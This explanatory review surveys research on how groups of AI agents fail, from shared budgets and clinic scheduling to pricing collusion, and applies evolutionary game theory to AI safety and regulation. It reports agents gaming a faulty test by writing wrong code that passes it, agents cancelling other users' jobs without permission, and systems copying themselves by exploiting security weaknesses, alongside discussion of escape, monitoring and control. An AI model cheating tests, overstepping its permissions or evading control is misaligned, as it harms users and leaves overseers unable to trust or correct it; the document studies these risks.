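Agents at work have users who want different things from the same calendar or budget, and they seldom face a payoff table. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent serving all users with a team of agents, one per user, that could message each other. In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. In another, four programmers needed the same machines to test their changes before a release. In a third, urgent patients needed appointments at a fully booked clinic.

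These are the results for two Anthropic models. The first two rows give the share of the best possible result, and the third gives the share of cases in which the clinic saw the urgent patient in time and found a new slot for the patient it had moved:

| | Opus 5, one agent for all | Opus 5, one agent each | Sonnet 5, one agent for all | Sonnet 5, one agent each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
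| Software release | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In a fourth setting, which involved group meal orders and travel bookings, the single agent honoured one user's special request about twice as often as the teams did.

Selfishness seems to explain little of why these agents fail. As the teams sharing a computing budget grew from 4 to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. In the group orders, agents often checked out before they read the message with the special request. When the researchers repeated Opus 5's failed orders and blocked checkout until the agent read its messages, 73% succeeded, compared with 46% in a plain rerun. In the clinic, three added instructions raised the Opus 5 teams to 95%, above the single agent.

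OpenAI and Qwen agents often cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without permission, about four to seven times a run. Sonnet 5 did this about once in every two runs, and Opus 5 never did. This behaviour looked the most selfish, but it is hard to classify because runs with such interference usually had better results for the group. Cancelling a stranger's unimportant job harms one user but may free the budget for something more valuable.

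### Copying a neighbour

Agents that can see one another's work can also pick up behaviour from it, even if nobody copies the agents themselves. Vaid (2026) studied this in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, using programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail the test, or report the fault. A cheating agent broke its instructions by writing code that gave the wrong answer to pass the test.

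When they worked alone, 7% of agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna cheated. Vaid then let agents open a file of their teammates' submissions and told them the system would accept code that passed the tests. The share that cheated was 44% when the file contained no cheats and 96% when it contained one accepted cheat. For the older GPT-4.1, the share rose from 9% to 86%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where the file contained an accepted cheat.

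Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent worked on one problem for several rounds and saw the latest code of six neighbours, but not whether the system had accepted it. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. The share of cheats rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When the honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, cheating reached only 12%.

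Experiments that differed only in the contents of a planted file show that seeing a cheat makes other agents cheat. But the planted cheat did not cause all of the cheating. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the test, and none did when they saw no other work.

This differs from the imitation behind the replicator equation, in which players copy whoever earned more. Vaid's agents copied accepted cheats most often, but they also copied rejected ones. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents who then saw those cheats in the record cheated too. One reason may be that they learned a method from the cheats, since no honest solution could pass the test.

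Suppose that six agents see each act of cheating and two of them copy it. One act leads to two in the next round and four in the round after, even if a reviewer rejects every one. Under selection, by contrast, a strategy that always earned nothing would die out. A company that removed every agent it caught cheating would be selecting against cheating, but new cases could keep appearing if the cheating agents' code stayed in the shared record.

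Cheating that spreads this way is also easier to lose. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents obeyed the rule. Within a single conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on the next problem, compared with 32% of agents that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated. The habit hardly passed from one agent to its successor, so selection would have little to act on unless the cheats entered a shared memory or later models' training data. Vaid leaves open whether that would make them last.

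### Selection pressures as a risk factor

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists selection pressures among seven factors that can make groups of AI agents fail. It uses the term for any force that determines which behaviours thrive and which disappear, including the training of a single model, developers' and users' choices about which systems to keep, and the spread of successful prompts and habits. This is broader than natural selection in Lewontin's sense, since training need not involve a population of competing systems. The paper also distinguishes selection pressure from competitive pressure, which can exist where nothing adapts.

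Selection pressures on AI agents could cause harm in three ways. Competition could favour traits such as aggression, deception and spite, especially if developers judge agents relative to one another, so that one agent's loss is another's gain. Training on human text and ratings could pass on human failings, such as the belief that the other side's gain must be one's own loss. And agents that keep adapting to one another could acquire skills that nobody intended. In one experiment, simple agents playing hide and seek learned to use tools and to work together.

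The first of these is closest to Hendrycks's argument, and Hammond and colleagues call it plausible rather than established. It has some support from Huynh and colleagues' single group of six, where copying whoever was ahead favoured the model that paid least. The second concerns what agents are like before anyone selects among them, so it does not depend on competition.

### Where the theory's assumptions fail

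Evolutionary game theory usually assumes that players' strategies vary independently, that players have no understanding of the game, and that their behaviour changes only when strategies with higher payoffs spread. Language models fit none of these assumptions very well.

Many agents run on the same model, and different companies' models learn from much the same text. Hammond and colleagues describe how this similarity could help in a prisoner's dilemma. A player who expects a similar opponent to make the same choice is choosing between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and should cooperate. Cobben and colleagues found that many models defected against copies of themselves, which suggests that models do not reliably reason this way. But their scenarios described the opponent as someone like a rival minister, so a model had little reason to expect that it was playing a copy of itself.

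Similarity among agents is harmful when they need to do different things. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, had nine agents choose between two servers in the last round before a deadline. One server could finish six jobs and the other two. All the agents learned that the larger server, which had been out of order, was working again. Every Claude Haiku 5.5 agent that knew how the server could recover chose the larger one, so three jobs failed while the smaller server stood idle. An agent that switched would have been certain to succeed instead of having a 6 in 9 chance. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), a shared warning had a similar effect on route choices. Ezaki and colleagues found that when they gave each agent a different number without saying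 what it was for, agents running on two other models spread out and finished more jobs.

Language models' training data also includes writing about the prisoner's dilemma. When Cobben and colleagues removed the stories and showed only the payoffs, models chose defection, the textbook answer, about 91% of the time. Adding the numbers to the stories lowered the share of best joint outcomes in the prisoner's dilemmas and games of chicken by 10.6 points. Training on game theory probably accounts for part of this, and it harms cooperation wherever a task looks like a formal game. But the same training data covers tit-for-tat, so a population of language models could start with many reciprocators and would not need clustering or luck to establish them.

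Wording can change agents' behaviour even when the payoffs stay the same. Adding one sentence about payoffs nearly ended Claude Haiku 4.5's pointless payments in the collective-risk game. In Rehm's replayed votes, changing one sentence raised agents' approval of their own removal from 2.5% to 91%. Such changes can help or harm cooperation, depending on who writes them. They also make new variants very easy to create, since anyone who wants a less cooperative agent may only need to edit its prompt.

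The habit of paying an equal share helps a group that faces a serious common danger but wastes money otherwise. Other agents can also exploit it. GPT-5.6 Luna paid about 20 units when it played with copies of itself, but only 10.5 when it played with five Grok players, who paid far more than they needed to. The models got this generosity from training, and nothing in the game would preserve it if users started copying whichever agent earns most.

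### Agents in real markets

Almost all of this evidence comes from simulations. Anthropic's researchers expect many more interactions between deployed agents soon, and are still very uncertain what these will look like at scale (*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, 2026). Some incidents are public, but they are poor evidence about competition. For example, Paliskara and colleagues mention a group of AI agents that hijacked a public wiki, but those agents shared a goal.

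Pricing software provides the best field evidence. In 2017, many German petrol stations adopted programs that adjusted their prices to conditions such as competitors' prices and the weather. A study by Assad and colleagues, cited by Hammond and colleagues, found that adoption raised profit margins by 28% in markets with two stations, and by 9% in all markets with more than one. Hammond and colleagues think the programs learned to collude, which would be cooperation between sellers at the drivers' expense.

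These programs were not language models. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) cites a study by Fish and colleagues as its evidence on language models. They placed pricing agents in simulated markets to see whether the agents would keep prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that such agents collude in simulations, but that companies have used them for pricing too recently for large-scale public data to exist.

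Agents can charge high prices without coordinating. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites research suggesting that some apparent collusion by learning programs comes from imperfect exploration. A program that has rarely tried a low price may never learn that undercutting its rival would increase its profit.

The simulations may also overstate the danger, because most of them use identical or nearly identical agents. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* models sellers that differ. A seller with poorer market data cannot reliably tell when a rival has undercut it, so it cannot credibly threaten to retaliate, and sellers find it harder to cooperate to keep prices high. Such differences would protect buyers, but the protection would weaken if competing sellers bought the same model and market data.

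## Changing what selection rewards

Differences between competing sellers happen to protect buyers from collusion. Most of the remedies researchers propose are deliberate, and each acts on one of the three Lewontin conditions. Developers could change which variants of AI systems appear. Governments or companies could control which systems are copied and what the copies inherit, and they could also change which behaviour helps a system spread.

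Whether a ban makes defection unprofitable depends on enforcement. Suppose a selfish AI system earns its owner 1 unit more per month than a cooperative one, and the owner pays a fine of 4 units whenever inspectors catch it. If they catch 20% of selfish systems each month, the expected fine is 0.8, so selfish systems still earn 0.2 more and keep spreading. If they catch 30%, the expected fine is 1.2 and cooperative systems spread instead. Weak enforcement also favors selfish systems that hide well.

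### Training, consciences and inspection

Developers have the most control over variation, because they train the systems. Hendrycks begins with training objectives, the measures of success that training rewards, and gives two examples of such measures going wrong. In 1908 a dog in Paris saved a drowning child from the Seine and got a steak. It kept rescuing children for steaks until people realised that it was pushing the children in. In colonial Delhi, the British government paid for dead cobras, so residents bred cobras. When the payments stopped, the breeders released their snakes, and the city had more cobras than before.

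Even a precise objective may promote the wrong values, since people disagree about morality. Hendrycks suggests that an AI system could simulate a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to how likely people think it is to be true. If utilitarians had 40% of the delegates, Kantians 30% and virtue ethicists 30%, the utilitarians would need allies to replace people with digital minds. The Kantians might insist on keeping people alive and agree in return to maximise their wellbeing.

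A training objective affects only the systems of the developer who uses it. It determines which answers become more likely during training, but it doesn't change what customers reward afterwards, so a less scrupulous rival can still outcompete that developer.

The same is true of an artificial conscience, a separate module that assesses the actions an agent is considering and blocks the immoral ones. It works even when nobody is watching. But in the earlier example of agents that could profit by breaking the law, the less scrupulous agent earned up to 6% more. An agent with a conscience would give up that profit, so its owner would gain by removing the module. People have already published thousands of open-weight variants without safeguards.

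Hendrycks also hopes that researchers will learn to find deceptive plans inside a neural network, perhaps by using other networks to inspect it. He warns, however, that neural networks may be too complex to understand. Inspection can make cooperation fitter if buyers or regulators act on the results, but it may have to be extremely accurate.

*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) models an economy in which AI-run machines produce both consumer goods and new machines. Suppose a normal machine makes one replacement for itself and one unit of goods. A faulty machine that makes 1.1 machines and 0.9 units of goods leaves more copies. If buyers know exactly how every machine's program works, the price of faulty machines falls, firms use fewer of them and they die out.

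Buyers who can measure machines' output only imperfectly miss small faults. Suppose a machine that diverts an extra share d of its output to making machines grows faster by d, but its lower price slows its growth by 20d². With d = 0.1, it gains 0.1 in growth and loses 0.2, so it dies out. With d = 0.01, it gains 0.01 and loses only 0.002, so it spreads, and another small fault can then spread the same way. Ely and Szentes proved that unless buyers have perfect information, the only stable outcome is one in which machines make only machines and people consume nothing.

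No government acts in this economy, and people can discourage a faulty machine only by paying less for it. Software also allows a more exact check, because an inspector can compare a copy with the approved original character by character and find any change. This would not work for a newly trained system, which has no approved original.

Hendrycks expects every safeguard to fail sometimes and recommends using several at once. If three safeguards each miss 10% of dangerous systems, and their failures are independent, only 0.1% of those systems get past all three. But a system that is good at deceiving people may get past all three for the same reason, and the share that gets through could then be close to 10%.

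### Controlling replication

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry put more weight on who can copy AI systems. In the abstract of their paper, reprinted by The Living Library, they propose to "gate replication", treat model variants as genetic material, and reshape selection to work against deception. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they want humans to have absolute central control over the reproduction of AI systems, because partial control favours the systems that escape it. They add that a system could be dangerous without superior intelligence, since even the rabies virus manipulates its hosts.

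Imperfect control can end a single escape if each escaped copy makes, on average, fewer than one new copy before somebody removes it. If that average is 0.5, an escape leads on average to one further copy in total before the line dies out, and if it is 0.9, to nine. Suppose that one copy in 10,000 has a change that lets it evade removal. After 1,000 escapes, the chance that such a copy has appeared is about 10% if the average is 0.5 and about 60% if it is 0.9. The case for absolute control is therefore strongest if escapes are common.

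They could become common if AI systems copy themselves without permission. Müller and colleagues cite tests in which systems did this by exploiting security weaknesses in other computers, so the controls would have to withstand the systems themselves as well as careless users.

Boudry expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software. He notes that defenders have caught up with each new virus long before it reached every computer. He thinks an escaped system could win permanently only by improving itself so fast that nobody had time to respond, which he finds very implausible. The history of viruses is good evidence about attackers that improve only as fast as human programmers can improve them, but weaker evidence about systems that redesign themselves, because defenders have needed time to respond.

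Absolute control would also have drawbacks. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is released, so developers would have to stop releasing them. Whoever held that control would decide which AI systems could exist, and Hendrycks warns that a small group in charge of advanced AI could build its own values into the technology and make those values nearly impossible to replace.

A ban on self-copying would keep selection under human control, which is necessary for the remedies that change what selection rewards. But it wouldn't make cooperation fitter among the systems that people copy, because customers could still spread an agent that breaks the law for them.

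Rana and Singh argue that regulators need measurable thresholds before they can apply such controls. They propose checking the five properties described earlier and having developers of high-impact agents keep lineage records of prompts, memories, tools and model versions, similar to an animal breeder's pedigrees.

An agent's release would depend on fixed conditions. The agent could not acquire cloud computers on its own or deploy itself without supervision. It would run in an isolated environment, and its developer would sign each variant digitally and be able to revoke it. Independent logs would record risky actions, and the agent would have to pass shutdown tests the developer had specified in advance.

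These conditions cover copying more clearly than selection. If a chatbot's maker automatically keeps the prompts that hold users longest, the chatbot could become more manipulative while meeting every condition, because it never copies or deploys itself. The lineage records would help only if someone read them.

### A coalition of AI systems

Hendrycks proposes a coalition of AI systems and people to restrain systems that are already selfish. He calls it a Leviathan, after Thomas Hobbes's idea of a collective that holds a monopoly on legitimate violence. Unlike an artificial conscience, the coalition would change the payoffs, so that a system that tried to seize power would lose by it. Hendrycks wants developers to build ways for AI systems with different aims to cooperate openly, and to build them early, because security has been hard to add to the internet after the fact.

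The coalition has the same weakness as human punishment, because each member gains by leaving the work to others. If one system controls 40% of all computing power and 30 others control 2% each, the 30 together outweigh it. But if ten stay out to save resources, the other 20 can only match it. Hendrycks notes that power often becomes very concentrated, which would make a coalition less effective.

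To keep the AI members from turning against people, Hendrycks suggests making AI systems depend on people's wellbeing to work properly, so that a system that harmed people would also harm its own chances of spreading. Cooperation would then be fitter for as long as the dependence lasted. He concedes that evolution might find a way around the requirement, and treats it as a short-term measure. He also advises against giving AI systems rights for several decades, since a right not to be switched off would limit people's influence over which systems survive.

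### When regulating a race helps

Hendrycks wants governments to regulate AI as they regulate aviation. In the United States, where a federal agency must approve new aircraft designs, deaths in commercial aviation fell by 95% in 20 years. Whether rules for AI developers would help depends partly on how the rules change the payoffs of competing developers.

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race in which developers copy rivals who do better. Safe developers pay for precautions. Unsafe developers skip them and work s times as fast, but risk a disaster that wipes out everything they have earned. The first to finish wins a large prize, which is shared if there is a tie.

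If the prize is close, other earnings hardly matter. Suppose that the prize is worth 100 and that skipping safety makes a developer 1.5 times as fast. Two safe developers get 50 each. Han and colleagues count earnings per unit of time, so if no disaster happens, an unsafe developer who beats a safe one gets 150, and two unsafe developers get 75 each. The expected payoffs are then:

| Risk of disaster | Safe against safe | Unsafe against safe | Safe against unsafe | Unsafe against unsafe |
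|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 120 | 0 | 60 |
| 60% | 50 | 60 | 0 | 30 |
| 90% | 50 | 15 | 0 | 7.5 |

At a risk of 60%, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. Each developer does better by skipping safety whatever the rival does, but if both skip it, both end up worse off than if both had been safe. A fine of 10 would cancel the gain from beating a safe rival, but a developer facing an unsafe rival would still do better by skipping safety. A fine above 30 would make safety the better choice in both cases, and safe developers would then spread.

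Regulation backfires when the risk is 20%, because two unsafe developers get 60 each and a rule that made both of them safe would lower each payoff by 10. When the risk is 90%, the race is a stag hunt. Safe developers take over if they start with more than about 18% of the population, so they need little help.

When the risk is above 1 − 1/s, which is 33% here, developers are better off if all of them are safe. Imitation favours safety when safe developers would earn more than unsafe ones in a population split evenly between the two, which requires a risk above 1 − 1/(3s), or 78%. Between 33% and 78%, developers gain from regulation but do not become safe without it. This range widens as more developers join the race, because a single unsafe developer can beat all the safe ones.

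Han and colleagues also studied developers who start out safe and then copy their rival's last move, as in tit-for-tat. Adding these developers doesn't shift the boundaries in a short race, because retaliating doesn't win back the prize.

In a long race, ordinary sales matter more than the distant prize, and too much monitoring can lower developers' earnings. Suppose sales are worth 4 a round, precautions cost 1, the risk of disaster is 10%, and inspectors catch unsafe developers half the time. Two safe developers earn 1 each and two unsafe ones 1.35 each. But an unsafe developer loses that round's sales to its rival when caught, so about 85% of developers end up safe. Han and colleagues conclude that less monitoring would increase welfare in such cases.

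But they measure welfare by the developers' average payoff, and even in their version with shared disasters, only the competitors share the damage. Suppose a disaster also did 100 of harm to the public. At a risk of 20%, each of two unsafe developers would earn 60 and cause an expected 20 of harm. The net benefit of 40 would be less than the 50 from a safe developer, so regulation would help after all. The model also assumes that a safe developer gets nothing when a disaster stops its rival. If the safe developer could then take the prize, safe and unsafe developers would coexist at a risk of 60%, as in a snowdrift game.

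Experiments with a similar race suggest that competitors respond to one another more than to the danger. Two players each run a company for at least five rounds, after which the race has a 20% chance of ending each round. Unsafe development always earns more in the current round but adds to the risk of losing everything at the end. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants were much more likely to choose unsafe development if their rival had just done so. They chose it somewhat less often at the highest level of risk, but the rival's last move was a far stronger predictor. A rule that keeps one developer from unsafe development may therefore make others less likely to choose it too.

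Language models are poor substitutes for people in such experiments. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reports that leading models playing this race followed more extreme policies than people did.

### Giving regulators a reason to regulate

A fine works only if somebody imposes it. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) adds regulators who, like the developers, copy whatever pays best. A careful regulator pays to write rules and catch unsafe developers. A careless one doesn't, but receives the same funding. Careless regulators therefore always do better, and developers have no reason to be safe. Harsher penalties change nothing, because nobody enforces them.

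Governments could pay regulators for each unsafe developer they catch. Suppose that careful regulation costs 1, punishing a developer costs another 1, and the reward is 5. If everyone uses AI, careful regulation pays only while more than a quarter of developers are unsafe. Below that, regulators become careless and unsafe developers return. This reward has the same problem as the payments for cobras, because regulators earn it only while there are unsafe developers to catch.

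Users can do better by refusing to adopt AI systems whose regulator has a bad record, because a careless regulator then loses its funding. If the funding is worth 4 and careful regulation costs 1, a careful regulator earns more than a careless one when more than a quarter of users do this, even if every developer is safe. Careful regulation then becomes the fitter strategy, which in turn makes safe development fitter.

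Users would need to know which regulators and developers to trust. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) adds commentators, who act as "soft" regulators because they can investigate developers. Good investigations take effort, so commentators need a reason to do them well.

Users can also check AI systems themselves, and they can save effort by checking less often once they trust a system. In the model by Bashir and colleagues, a user might check a system in each of the first three rounds and then check each later round with a 10% probability. Over ten rounds this takes 3.7 checks on average instead of ten, and it exposes an unsafe developer just as early. But the model assumes that a developer is either always safe or always unsafe. A real developer could behave well for three rounds and then cut corners, with only a 10% chance of being caught in each round.

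### Reducing the competition

Hendrycks also wants companies and countries to cooperate closely enough to remove the pressure to compete. He points to treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, which rivals signed. An agreement to develop AI safely would not by itself remove the incentive to defect. In the race above, at a risk of 60%, a developer that broke the agreement would expect 60 instead of 50, so the others would need a way to detect and punish violations.

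Reducing competition doesn't always make AI safer. Boudry cites Will Rinehart's argument that the pressure to release new models has given companies strong incentives to build better alignment tools, and that models now score better on alignment tests. If customers reward aligned models, ending competition would remove that reward.

Other proposals would change the payoffs and leave the competition in place. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* mentions shared safety tests and the Windfall Clause, a proposal to spread extraordinary profits from AI more widely, and asks when such schemes reduce competitive pressure.

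Shared tests could make precautions faster, so developers would gain less speed by skipping them. But in the race model, even if unsafe developers were only 1.1 times as fast as safe ones, imitation would favour them unless the risk was above 70%, because whoever finishes first takes the whole prize, however narrow the lead.

Taxing every prize at the same rate would not help either, since 60 and 50 would shrink in proportion. Making the winner share the prize with the loser would help. If the winner had to give up a quarter of it, an unsafe developer would expect 45 against a safe rival, less than the 50 it would expect from being safe. Safe developers would still need to start as more than 75% of the population to take over. If the winner had to give up more than half, being safe would give a higher expected payoff whatever the rival did. However, the loser would have to collect its share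 after the race, when the winner might control the world's most powerful AI system.
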